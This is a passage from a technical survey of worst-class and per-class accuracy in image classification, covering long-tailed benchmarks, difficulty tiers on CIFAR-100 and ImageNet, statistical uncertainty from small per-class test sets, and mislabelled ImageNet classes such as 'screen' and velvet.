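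Progress since 2023 is hard to judge from these figures. On CIFAR100-LT, Zhu and colleagues' worst-class accuracy of 18% is only three test images better than the 15% Du and Wu got from PaCo with two heads, while mean accuracy is six points higher. The networks differ, and Zhu and colleagues give the imbalance ratio as 200 in their description of the data but 100 in their main table. They also used their own version of ImageNet-LT, in which class sizes decay exponentially with a ratio of 100. Its smallest class has about 13 images, while the smallest in Liu and colleagues' standard version has five, so the 22% cannot be compared with Du and Wu's 2%.

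Pre-training has had a much larger effect on the group averages. When Zhu and colleagues started from a network already trained on other images, accuracy with plain cross-entropy on CIFAR100-LT rose from 41.4% to 70.5%, and accuracy on the Few group rose from 15.2% to 50.5%. On Places-LT, *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) reports 53.8% for the rare classes, compared with 25.3% for Liu and colleagues' own method in 2019. But the "Few" label only reflects the number of images in the cut dataset. A pre-trained model may have already been trained on thousands of other pictures of the same thing, so the label no longer shows how rare the class was in all the data used to train the model.

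Pre-training helps less when the classes are unlike the pre-training data. *SciLT* (2026) finds that fine-tuning pre-trained models brings large gains on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, especially for rare classes, but only marginal ones on iNaturalist, which requires telling thousands of similar species apart. *LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Without further training, CLIP already beat many earlier methods on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, and training a classifier on top of it helped mainly the common classes. The two findings are consistent if pre-training is what improves accuracy on the rare classes and later training on the uneven data mostly helps the common ones.

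More fine-tuning can undo some of the benefit. When Shi and colleagues retrained all of CLIP's weights on ImageNet-LT, accuracy rose on common classes but fell so much on rare ones that overall accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 73.6% when they trained only the classifier. On Places-LT, the figures were 46.6% and 48.4%. They found that full retraining made the features of rare-class training images differ from those of test images in the same class. Adjusting only 0.1% to 2% of the weights worked better.

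Pre-training can raise a method's score without helping it cope with imbalance, since a stronger network would also do better on balanced data. De Alvis and Seneviratne describe a measure that separates the two effects, called relative accuracy. It divides a method's accuracy after long-tailed training by the best accuracy the same network reaches with balanced training data, using either that method or plain cross-entropy. On ImageNet-LT, focal loss, which gives more weight to images the network finds hard, has an accuracy of 45.8% and a relative accuracy of 79.9%. RIDE has 55.5% and 92.2%, so it loses about 8% of the accuracy that balanced data would have given it. Relative accuracy is still a ratio of averages, so a class with zero accuracy affects it as little as it affects the mean. Zhu and colleagues give no worst-class figures for their pre-trained networks, so it is unclear whether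 the worst class improved when accuracy in the Few group rose from 15.2% to 50.5%.

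## Balanced CIFAR-100 and ImageNet: classes grouped by difficulty

Accuracy varies greatly from class to class on the full versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even though every class has the same or nearly the same number of training images. Grouping these classes by frequency would put them all in the Many group, so researchers group them by how accurately a model classifies them.

### The ImageNet organisers' analysis

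*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by the competition's organisers, includes an early analysis of accuracy by class. For each of the 1,000 classes, they took the highest accuracy that any entry reached between 2012 and 2014, including entries that used extra training data. They called the result "optimistic" because no single model achieved all of these accuracies.

This composite averages 94.6%, compared with 93.3% for GoogLeNet, the best single entry. It scores 100% on 121 classes, such as red fox and stingray, but 59.0% on the hardest class. Hook, water bottle, velvet and restaurant are among the hardest. No entry in those three years did better than 59% on the hardest class, so every model had a worst-class accuracy of 59% or less.

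Even these figures come from a lenient measure, top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the model's five predictions. The organisers allowed five because each image has only one label but may show several objects. If an image shows a strawberry next to an apple, the model has no way to tell which one the label names. The organisers had also tried top-1 accuracy, but it ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 they used only top-5.

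Top-1 and top-5 accuracy can still differ widely for a single class. If a model's first guess for every picture of a screen is "monitor" and its second is "screen", its top-5 accuracy on screens is 100% and its top-1 accuracy is zero. Top-5 accuracy therefore hides confusion between similar-looking classes, and the 59% top-5 figure can't be compared with the top-1 figures in the rest of this section.

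The organisers also looked for object properties associated with low accuracy. The share of the image that an object fills correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.14). The composite did better on objects that are large in real life, such as churches, than on small ones, and better on textured objects than on plain ones such as punching bags.

### Easy, medium and hard thirds

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Classes Are Not Equal*, turned this kind of observation into a standard way of reporting results. (This is a different Cui from the one who introduced the exponential method behind CIFAR100-LT.) They modelled their three groups on Many, Medium and Few, with difficulty in place of frequency:

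1. Train a reference model on the balanced dataset. They used ResNet-50 for ImageNet and WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-100, both convolutional networks.
2. Rank the classes by the reference model's accuracy on each.
3. Cut the ranking into equal thirds, called easy, medium and hard. A third is about 333 classes on ImageNet and 33 on CIFAR-100.
4. For every other model, average the per-class accuracies over the same three sets of classes.

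| Dataset and model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall | Best class | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 77.8% | 100% | 16% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 94.1% | 82.6% | 61.5% | 79.4% | 100% | 16% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 95.4% | 86.6% | 68.9% | 83.6% | 100% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 89.8% | 81.4% | 68.5% | 79.8% | 98% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 92.2% | 83.2% | 70.1% | 81.7% | 98% | 57% |

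ResNet-50's best ImageNet class is "ostrich" and its worst is "screen", which it recognises in only 8 of 50 test images. Part of that failure comes from the labels. With labels that allow several objects per image, worst-class accuracy is 45%. On balanced CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy is far above the 0% to 18% that models reach on the long-tailed version, so balance helps, but a gap of about 22 points remains between the easy and hard thirds of the classes.

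Better models narrow the gap between tiers, at least in percentage points. ViT-B, a vision transformer, is 2.3 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on the easy tier and 9.5 points more accurate on the hard one. But ResNet-50 already made few mistakes on easy classes, and ViT-B removes a third of them, compared with just under a quarter of those on hard classes. Worst-class accuracy rises by two images out of 50.

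The hard-tier average also follows overall accuracy closely. Cui and colleagues pre-trained the ViT-B in the table by hiding parts of images and making the network fill them in. Without pre-training, and with a shorter training run, ViT-B scores 77.1% overall and 92.2%, 79.6% and 59.6% on the three tiers. These figures are almost the same as ResNet-50's, although the two networks process images quite differently. From ResNet-50 to the pre-trained ViT-B, the hard tier gains about 1.6 points for every point of overall accuracy. A method that raises the hard tier at about that rate may not be helping hard classes beyond what its gain in overall accuracy would predict.

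*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* also uses this format, for a much smaller network, ResNet-32, on CIFAR-100. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy is 84.5%, 71.0% and 56.7% on the three tiers and 70.9% overall.

### Which classes are easy and which are hard

The supplement to *Classes Are Not Equal* shows ostriches, macaws and trilobites as typical easy classes on ImageNet, and velvet, water jugs and screwdrivers as typical hard ones. Velvet was also among the hardest classes in 2014, with different networks and a more lenient measure. Cui and colleagues point out that a picture of velvet may also be a picture of a bag, or of clothes on a person or a pet.

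Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, trained five copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and found an accuracy of 95% on motorcycles and 51% on boys. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the same type of network still recognises only 89% of cats, against an average of 95%.

Cui and colleagues also tested five fine-grained datasets, each made up of varieties of one kind of thing. For these they report accuracy only for the best and worst classes. The best class is above 90% in nearly every case. Worst-class accuracy depends heavily on whether the network was trained from scratch or started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

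| Dataset | Classes | ResNet-18, scratch | ResNet-18, pre-trained | ResNet-50, scratch | ResNet-50, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 37 | 29.2% | 41.0% | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| StanfordCars | 196 | 28.6% | 44.8% | 31.0% | 40.0% |
| Flowers102 | 102 | 4.8% | 50.0% | 4.7% | 50.0% |
| Food101 | 101 | 48.8% | 57.2% | 55.2% | 48.4% |
| FGVCAircraft | 102 | 20.6% | 33.3% | 9.0% | 39.3% |

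Cui and colleagues conclude that pre-training significantly raises worst-class accuracy. It does on four of the datasets, but on Food101 worst-class accuracy falls by almost seven points with ResNet-50 and by just under one with ResNet-34. Food101 has 750 training images per class, while StanfordCars has about 40 and FGVCAircraft about 33. Pre-training may therefore help the worst class mainly when training images are scarce, which would fit the results on long-tailed data.

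A much larger training set does not remove the gap either. Cui and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, as a classifier without further training. Its accuracy was 99% on the best class and 11% on the worst in CIFAR-100, and 100% on the best and 33% on the worst in Oxford-IIIT Pet.

### One ranking for all models, or a new one for each

Under the tier protocol, "hard" classes are those on which the reference model, ResNet-50, did badly. The same three sets of classes are used for every other model, so a reader can see how accuracy on the hard classes changes. The drawback is that a new model may do badly on different classes.

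Suppose there are only three classes, and the reference model scores 90%, 80% and 40% on them. A second model scores 90%, 40% and 80%. If the tiers stay fixed, accuracy on the hard tier appears to double from 40% to 80%. If the classes are ranked again for the second model, accuracy on the hard tier is still 40%, because the third class improved but the second class fell to 40%.

The direction of this effect is predictable. Let $H$ be the reference model's hard third, with $k$ classes, and let $a_i$ be the accuracy of any model on class $i$. Worst-k accuracy is the lowest average that any $k$ classes can give, so

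$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in H} a_i \;\ge\; \text{Worst@}k .$$

The reference model's hard-tier average equals its accuracy on its own worst third of classes. For every other model, the hard-tier average is at least as high as its accuracy on its own worst third, and usually higher. ViT-B's 68.9% is therefore an upper limit on its worst-third accuracy. If the ResNet-50 in the table is the reference model, its 59.4% is its actual worst-third accuracy, and the true gain is at most 9.5 points. The easy tier has the opposite bias, since no other model can score higher on it than on its own best third. Both effects make a new model's accuracy look more even across classes than it is. Chance adds to this, because some classes land in the hard tier through bad luck on their 50 test images.

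The size of the effect depends on how much models agree about which classes are hard. Cui and colleagues plotted per-class accuracy for several networks, with classes in the order set by the reference model, and all the curves fall from left to right in a similar way. Agreement is therefore substantial, though the plots do not quantify it. Reporting each model's worst-k accuracy next to its accuracy on the fixed tiers would show how large the effect is, with almost no extra work.

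Cui and colleagues also changed the reference model between experiments. For the fine-grained datasets, they ranked the classes with ResNet-18, with separate rankings for networks trained from scratch and for pre-trained networks. For CLIP, they ranked the ImageNet classes by a CLIP model's accuracy. The "hard" tier in their CLIP results can therefore contain different classes from the "hard" tier in the table above.

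### What a third can hide

Dividing the classes into thirds is an arbitrary choice. Pukowski and Osmani compare the ten easiest classes of CIFAR-100 with the ten hardest, and also split all the classes into two groups, easier and harder than average. The two groups differ by 16.5 points with ResNet-18. The easy and hard thirds differ by 22.1 points with WideResNet-34-10, and the best and worst single classes by 41. The different networks account for some of this, but dividing the classes into smaller groups generally gives a larger gap between the easiest and hardest, so a gap means little unless readers know how the classes were grouped.

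They also report the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the class accuracies from their own median. They include it because a few extreme classes barely affect it, but this also makes it a poor way to detect failing classes. If 60 classes score 85% and the other 40 score 10%, the median is 85% and more than half the distances are zero, so the median absolute deviation is also zero.

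A third of ImageNet is about 333 classes, so if accuracy on one class fell from 100% to 0%, the tier average would drop by only 0.3 points, and a reader could easily miss it. On CIFAR-100, the tier average would drop by three points.

As with frequency groups, a tier's moderate average can hide failing classes. A hard tier with 250 classes at 74% and 83 at 16% would average 59.5%, almost exactly ResNet-50's figure. Cui and colleagues report the worst class alongside the tiers. For ResNet-50 this is "screen", and its 16% accuracy shows that the hard tier is not uniform. It doesn't show whether dozens of other classes do about as badly, which a worst-10 or worst-50 average would.

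Ranking the classes by precision instead of recall would produce much the same tiers. Pukowski and Osmani found that, on balanced data, the correlation between recall and precision across classes was 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on CIFAR-100. A class that the model often misses is usually also one whose label it often gives to images of other classes.

### Other definitions of difficulty

Difficulty tiers are based on one model's final accuracy, so for that model, hard classes have low accuracy by definition. Other definitions of difficulty use different data or a different point in training.

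Sinha, Ohashi and Nakamura (2020), in *Class-Wise Difficulty-Balanced Loss for Solving Class-Imbalance*, measure difficulty during training and use it to steer the training. After each pass through the data, they test the network on a separate balanced set of images. With $a_{c,t}$ for its accuracy on class $c$ after pass $t$, the difficulty of the class and the weight of its images in the next pass are

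$$d_{c,t} = 1 - a_{c,t}, \qquad w_{c,t} = d_{c,t}^{\,\tau} .$$

The exponent $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss favours hard classes, and it grows with the current gap between classes. They measure that gap as

$$b_t = \frac{\max_c a_{c,t}}{\min_c a_{c,t} + \varepsilon} - 1,$$

where the small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. In the 2020 version, $\tau = 2/(1+e^{-b_t})$, which lies between 1 and 2. The extended version, Sinha, Ohashi and Nakamura (2022), in *Class-Difficulty Based Methods for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, mostly uses $\tau = 10/(1+e^{-b_t}) - 5$, which lies between 0 and 5.

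The change from the 2020 formula to the 2022 formula has a large effect on the weights. For a network with 90% accuracy on its best class and 40% on its worst, the difficulties are 0.1 and 0.6, and $b_t$ is about 1.25. Under the 2020 formula, $\tau$ is about 1.6 and an image from the worst class counts 16 times as much as one from the best. Under the 2022 formula, $\tau$ is about 2.8 and it counts more than 140 times as much. Under both formulas, a class with 100% accuracy on the separate set gets a weight of zero, so its images don't contribute to the loss until the network makes mistakes on that class again.

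Sinha and colleagues designed this loss for long-tailed data, where they doubted that the number of images in a class is the best guide to its difficulty. On ImageNet-LT, a small network scored 45% on a class with 1,246 training images and 95% on a class with 150. Their 2022 loss raised overall accuracy on CIFAR100-LT from 38.2% to 42.6%. A fixed exponent of 1.5 gave 42.7%, so on that dataset adjusting $\tau$ mainly avoided a search for a good value. In *Difficulty-Net*, Sinha and Ohashi (2023) found that the best formula for difficulty varies by dataset, and trained a network to predict difficulty instead.

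Unlike the tiers, this measure changes as the network learns. It also uses images outside the test set, so a class cannot count as hard merely because of chance errors on the test images.

Pukowski and Osmani start from individual training images. For an image with true class $y$, the margin is the network's score for $y$ minus its highest score for any other class. They average the margin over all $T$ passes through the data,

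$$\text{AUM}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{i\ne y} z_i^{(t)}(x)\Big),$$

and then average over the images of a class, where a low value means a hard class. The margin contains information that the probability of the correct label lacks. In one of their examples, a network gives a picture of a frog a 49.7% chance of being a frog and a 48.8% chance of being a deer. The 49.7% alone suggests medium difficulty, but the margin of one point shows that the network has nearly confused the two.

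Some researchers try to identify hard classes without relying on a classifier's accuracy. *Delving into Semantic Scale Imbalance* (2022) computes a "semantic scale" for each class directly from its data. *Predicting and Enhancing the Fairness of DNNs* (2023) treats each image as a point in space and uses the curvature of the shape that a class's images form. If a team can identify the hard classes from the data alone, it can collect more images of them before training.

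### Hard classes and hard examples

The difficulty of a class does not determine the difficulty of every image in it. ResNet-50 makes about 11,100 errors on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Based on the tier averages, about 61% of these errors fall in the hard third of the classes and 10% in the easy third. The network therefore misclassifies more than a thousand images from easy classes and correctly labels nearly 10,000 from hard classes.

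The two notions are still closely linked. Pukowski and Lu (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance*, counted the hard images in each class and compared the counts with the class error rates. Early in training, the images of a class move closer together inside the network, and later they spread out again. One definition of hard images was "stragglers", the images that the network misclassifies at the turning point. Two other definitions select the images on which the network is least certain, measured by its confidence or by a related score called energy.

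On MNIST (handwritten digits), the correlation between the number of hard images in a class and its error rate was 0.95 for stragglers, 0.94 for confidence and 0.91 for energy. For stragglers, it was 0.96 on KMNIST (Japanese characters) and 0.99 on FashionMNIST (clothing). Some of the correlation is to be expected, since a class with many misclassified images halfway through training will tend to have many at the end. Each figure is also based on just ten classes, from an easy dataset and a very small network, so the same figures can't be assumed for ImageNet.

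Pukowski and Lu's three definitions of a hard image differ far more on individual images than on classes. On MNIST, the confidence and energy methods share 87% of their hard images, but each shares less than half with the straggler method. Under all three, the number of hard images in a class still correlates closely with class error. For a user who wants to know where a model is weak, class difficulty looks like a steadier measure than image difficulty.

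The distinction matters most for training methods that give extra weight to whatever is hard. Focal loss weights each image by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label and $\gamma$ is set by the user. On long-tailed data, this can put most of the extra weight on common classes, because they have more hard images in total even though rare classes have a higher proportion of them. Sinha and colleagues (2022) counted the images with a focal weight above 0.8 on CIFAR100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 200. For almost all of training, most of these images came from the Many group, and the final network was over 60 points more accurate on Many classes than on Few. Weighting by class difficulty instead raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the Few group, 5.1 on Medium and 1.7 overall.

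That argument depends on unequal class sizes. On a balanced dataset, a class with a higher proportion of hard images also has more of them, so weighting individual images should already give the hard classes more weight. Sinha and colleagues expect weights on individual images to work better when class sizes are similar and the images within a class vary a lot. For example, if most cars in a dataset are blue and a few are red or green, weights on individual images can be higher for the red and green cars, while a class weight is the same for every car.

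So far, the evidence from balanced data does not support this. Cui and colleagues tested two methods on CIFAR-100, LfF and JTT, which give extra weight to training images that an auxiliary or earlier network gets wrong. Accuracy on the hard tier fell by 2.4 points with LfF and 0.5 points with JTT, and accuracy on the easy and medium tiers also fell.

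## How far a worst-class figure can be trusted: small test sets and wrong labels

ResNet-50's worst-class accuracy of 16% on ImageNet comes from 50 photographs labelled "screen", of which the network classified eight correctly. Another 50 photographs of screens could easily have given 10% or 24%. "Screen" also scored lowest of a thousand classes, and the lowest of many noisy scores is usually below the class's true accuracy. Some of the 42 errors may also have been reasonable answers to photographs with questionable labels.

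### Sampling error with 50 images per class

A model's true accuracy on a class is the share it would label correctly out of an unlimited supply of similar images. A test estimates that share from a sample. If the model gets $x$ of $n$ images right, the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for the true accuracy:

$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}},\qquad z=1.96 .$$

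If a model classifies 8 of a class's 50 test images correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its true accuracy on that class runs from 8% to 29%. A simpler textbook formula is unreliable near zero. If none of the 50 are correct, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the true accuracy is certainly zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%. A class with a true accuracy of 5% has a 7.7% chance ($0.95^{50}$) of scoring zero on 50 images, so a model may well recognise some members of a class that scores 0%.

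| Worst-class result | Correct images | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT, PaCo | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8 of 50 | 16% | 8% to 29% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 10 of 50 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| CIFAR100-LT, RIDE | 2 of 100 | 2% | 1% to 7% |
| CIFAR100-LT, PaCo | 5 of 100 | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| CIFAR100-LT, PaCo + GML, two heads | 15 of 100 | 15% | 9% to 23% |
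| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 57 of 100 | 57% | 47% to 66% |

The intervals for ResNet-50 and ViT-B overlap almost completely, so the two extra images are no evidence that ViT-B is better on its worst class. To detect a rise from 16% to 21% four times out of five, a researcher would need about 950 test images per class for each model, nearly twenty times what ImageNet has. (Testing both models on the same images reduces the number somewhat.)

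On CIFAR100-LT, the worst-class figures of 2% to 5% that Du and Wu list for methods from BSCE to PaCo can't be distinguished from one another either. The rise from 5% to 15% that they report is firmer than the overlapping intervals suggest. A minimum of 15% means that at least 15 images were classified correctly in each of the 100 classes, and a class with a true accuracy of 5% would reach 15 only about once in 7,000 tests. A high minimum is stronger evidence than a low one, because bad luck in a single class is enough to produce a low one.

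iNaturalist 2018, with its three test images per species, shows the problem at its worst. A class can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If a model had a true accuracy of 70% on all 8,142 species, about 220 of them would still score zero by chance ($0.3^3 \times 8{,}142$). Worst-class accuracy would be 0% for this model and for almost any other.

The Wilson interval also assumes that each image is a separate draw, which isn't always true. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that 34 of the 50 validation images of "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires. A model will probably get most of the 34 right or most of them wrong, depending on whether it recognises the building. The class therefore behaves more like 17 images than 50, and the true interval is wider than the formula gives.

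### The lowest of a thousand noisy figures

These intervals apply to a class chosen in advance, but the worst class is chosen because it scored lowest. The effect of that choice is easiest to see when all classes have the same true accuracy.

Suppose all 1,000 ImageNet classes had the same true accuracy of 77.8%, ResNet-50's overall figure. With 50 images per class, the standard error of a class's accuracy would be

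$$\sqrt{\frac{0.778\times 0.222}{50}} \approx 5.9 \text{ points}.$$

If the sampling errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 1,000 such figures falls on average 3.24 standard errors below the mean, at about 59%. The worst class would then appear almost 19 points below average even though all the classes have the same true accuracy.

Dividing the classes into easy, medium and hard thirds has a similar effect. The lowest third of a normal distribution averages 1.09 standard deviations below the mean, and the highest third averages 1.09 above. If the same images are used to rank and score the classes, chance alone gives an easy-to-hard gap of 2.18 standard errors, or about 13 points.

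| | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 77.8% | 81.7% |
| Test images per class | 50 | 100 |
| Standard error for one class | 5.9 points | 3.9 points |
| Worst class from chance alone | 59% | 72% |
| Observed worst class | 16% | 57% |
| Easy-to-hard gap from chance alone | 13 points | 8 points |
| Observed easy-to-hard gap | 33.7 points | 22.1 points |

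These figures are normal approximations. An exact binomial calculation puts the worst ImageNet class at 57% rather than 59%, because accuracies near 80% have a longer tail below than above. Chance can't explain the observed results under either calculation, since ResNet-50's accuracy on "screen" is more than ten standard errors below the average.

It would be wrong, though, to subtract 13 points from 33.7 and call the rest real. When classes truly differ, most of them land in the right third regardless of luck, and chance mainly moves those near a boundary. Write $m$ for the mean accuracy, $\tau^2$ for the variance of the true class accuracies and $s^2$ for the variance of the measured ones. With $n$ test images per class,

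$$s^2 = \tau^2 + \frac{m(1-m)-\tau^2}{n} .$$

A gap of 33.7 points corresponds to a measured standard deviation of about 15.4 points (33.7 / 2.18). Solving the equation gives a true standard deviation of 14.4 points, so the ratio $\tau^2/s^2$ is 0.87. If the same thirds were scored on new images, the expected gap would be 0.87 × 33.7, or about 29 points. Selection therefore adds about four points to the gap on ImageNet, and the same calculation gives about three on CIFAR-100. The bell-shaped model is only a rough guide, because real class accuracies bunch near the top and trail off towards zero, but the inflation is clearly a small part of the gap.

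Selection affects the figure for a single worst class more. If the true accuracies follow a beta distribution (a standard model for proportions) with the mean and spread just given, the expected accuracy of "screen" on new images is about 24%, which is eight points above the published figure but still very poor.

The selection effect also partly applies to a second network tested on the same images. That network will often be marked wrong on the same blurred or mislabelled photographs that lowered a class's rank for the reference model of Cui and colleagues.

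The same noise can make accuracy look too high when the best setting is chosen separately for each class. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, tested SigLIP 2, which, like CLIP, compares an image with a written description of each class. Averaging several wordings of the descriptions gave an overall accuracy of 85.1% on the ImageNet validation set. Using the validation labels to pick the best wording for each class gave 90.0%. Volkov and colleagues present this as an upper bound, since a user without those labels could not make the same choices. The class "polecat" contains no origami, yet a wording that described the image as origami scored 84% on it, while the next best wording scored 52%.

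Comparisons between many methods carry the same risk. Among the seven layer-by-layer networks described earlier, each tested on 1,000 cat images, the best and worst differed by 5.7 points in accuracy on cats. If all seven were equally good and their errors were independent, the gap between best and worst would still average about 3.6 points. The observed gap is larger, but it exceeds chance by less than it would seem to if those two networks were compared on their own.

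### Splits, repeats and intervals

Researchers can avoid the selection effect simply by ranking the classes on one set of images and scoring them on another. They can hold back some training images for the ranking. Fifty per class is about 4% of ImageNet's training data and a tenth of CIFAR-100's. Or they can split the test set in half, rank the classes on one half and score them on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results.

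Ranking classes on one set of images and scoring them on another slightly understates the true gap between the easiest and hardest thirds, because some classes still end up in the wrong third. Under the normal model for ImageNet, the true gap is about 31 points. Ranking and scoring on the same 50 images gives 34, ranking on a separate 50 gives 29, and splitting the existing 50 between ranking and scoring gives 28. The last two methods give figures that are too low, but they do not create a gap where none exists.

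Accuracy also varies with the random starting weights and the order of the training images, so Pukowski and Osmani trained five copies of ResNet-18 and averaged the results. Repeated runs also show whether the same class comes last each time, but they don't make the test set any larger. If all five copies get the same eight screens right, they provide no more information about other screens than one copy would.

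An interval computed from repeated runs covers only what changed between those runs. In another experiment, Volkov and colleagues gave SigLIP 2 one randomly chosen reference image per class, repeated this 2,500 times, and reported an accuracy of 46.57%, plus or minus 0.03 points. That margin reflects only the choice of reference images, because the 50,000 test images stayed the same. Sampling error from the test images alone would be about 0.4 points, more than ten times as large.

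To account for uncertainty from the choice of test images, a researcher can use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set at random from the existing one, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports bootstrap intervals over images and also fits a curve on a random half of the ImageNet validation images before testing it on the other half. The bootstrap works well for averages, but for a minimum it tends to give values below the observed one, because resampling adds more noise to a figure that chance has already lowered.

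Averaging over more classes reduces the sampling error. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error on ImageNet. The accuracies for the worst 10 and worst 50 classes are assumed for illustration.

| Measure | Test images | Accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst class | 50 | 16% | about 10 points |
| Worst 10 classes | 500 | 25% (assumed) | 4 points |
| Worst 50 classes | 2,500 | 35% (assumed) | 2 points |
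| Hard third | about 16,650 | 59.4% | 0.7 points |
| All classes | 50,000 | 77.8% | 0.4 points |

On CIFAR-100, the hard tier is a third of the classes and has only about 3,300 test images, so its accuracy has a margin of error of 1.6 points. A half-point gain is smaller than that margin and needs support from repeated runs or from a comparison on the same images.

The stable measures can also hide a failing class, because accuracy on one ImageNet class can collapse and move the hard-tier average by less than its margin of error. Worst-10 or worst-50 accuracy seems a reasonable compromise, since it focuses on the failing classes but uses hundreds or thousands of images. Choosing the lowest classes on the same test images still makes these averages too low, though the bias is smaller than for a single worst class. Ranking the classes on a separate set of images corrects both.

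### Pictures with more than one right label

More images would not fix wrong labels. ImageNet's creators searched the web for pictures of each class and asked crowd workers whether the named object was present. Kisel and colleagues point out that the workers saw no alternative labels. A picture of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse could pass the check under any of those names, but the dataset records only the name used in the search.

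Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation set to allow several correct answers. They call the result ReaL, for "reassessed labels", and produced it in five steps:

1. They collected candidate labels from 19 image classifiers and the original dataset, an average of 13 per image.
2. Five experts labelled 256 images. Using these as a standard, the team found six models whose suggestions covered 97.1% of the correct labels with only 7.4 candidates per image.
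3. Where all the models agreed with the original label, the team kept it. This left 24,889 images to check.
4. Five people judged each remaining image, answering yes, no or maybe for up to eight candidate labels at a time.
5. A statistical model estimated how reliable each person was and combined the answers. For animals, which are hard for non-experts, the original label counted as a sixth opinion.

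The process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team discarded the remaining 3,163 images, which ended up with no label. Under ReaL accuracy, a model's top prediction counts as correct if it matches any of the image's labels.

Cui and colleagues rescored ResNet-50 with these labels, which raised its worst-class accuracy from 16% to 45%. The best class stayed at 100%, so the gap between the best and worst classes shrank from 84 points to 55. If they still grouped the images by original label, every class now scores at least 45%, so "screen" gained at least 29 points without any change to the network. The worst class may now be a different one. With 40 to 50 images, its interval runs from about 31% to 60%, so the 45% is no more precise than the 16%.

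The original labels can also make a model look too good. Beyer and colleagues calculated how well an ideal model would do if it knew all the ReaL labels of an image and picked one at random. For class $c$, with $L_i$ the set of ReaL labels of image $i$, its expected accuracy against the original labels is

$$\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\frac{1}{|L_i|} ,$$

where the sum covers the $n_c$ images whose original label is among the new ones. This comes to 29.9% for "desktop computer", because 87% of those pictures also contain a monitor and 78% a keyboard. Yet Noisy Student, one of the best networks of the time, scored 71.1% on the class, and even the much older VGG16 scored 60.0%. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned which of several correct labels the dataset tends to use. They found 253 classes on which the ideal model scored below 90%, not counting animal classes that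 are hard to tell apart.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) found further evidence of such learning after relabelling the whole validation set. On images with at least one valid ImageNet class, accuracy rose by 5.1 points for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, but by only 0.05 points for EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's own labels. Correcting the labels can leave the overall accuracy of a network trained on the original ones almost unchanged, even if accuracy on its worst class rises a great deal.

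### The classes with the most label problems

Kisel and colleagues' 2024 study identified 151 problem classes in 48 groups. They started from classes on which a strong network made many errors, clustered them automatically and checked the clusters by hand. Most of the problems involve one of four relationships:

| Relationship between classes | Examples |
|---|---|
| One is a special case of the other | Bathtub and tub; African elephant and tusker |
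| One is a part of the other | Space bar and computer keyboard; car wheel and sports car |
| The names mean nearly the same | Laptop and notebook; sunglasses and sunglass |
| The objects usually appear together | Sea anemone and anemone fish; microphone and stage |

OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, scored 73.5% on the problem classes and 86.6% on the others. Some of that 13-point gap is expected, because the team started with classes on which another network had low accuracy.

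Class names that are near-synonyms limit worst-class accuracy, however good the model is. Suppose two classes contain indistinguishable pictures, and a model answers with the first name for a share $q$ of them. Its expected accuracy is $q$ on the first class and $1-q$ on the second, so the lower of the two can't exceed 50%. A model that always chose the first name would score 100% on the first class and 0% on the second, so a worst-class accuracy near zero can result from a consistent choice between two equally good names.

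"Screen" seems to have this problem. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) lists a picture labelled "screen" among its examples of ImageNet errors, with "monitor" as the similar class. Volkov and colleagues (2026) label a picture of a cathode-ray screen as screen, monitor, keyboard and website, and the first two names apply to the same object. They also say that velvet often needs a second label, because a picture of velvet usually shows something made of it. Beyer and colleagues give an example of a "water jug" that is really a water bottle. Velvet and water jugs were among Cui and colleagues' typical hard classes, so at least some of the difficulty with these two classes comes from the labels.

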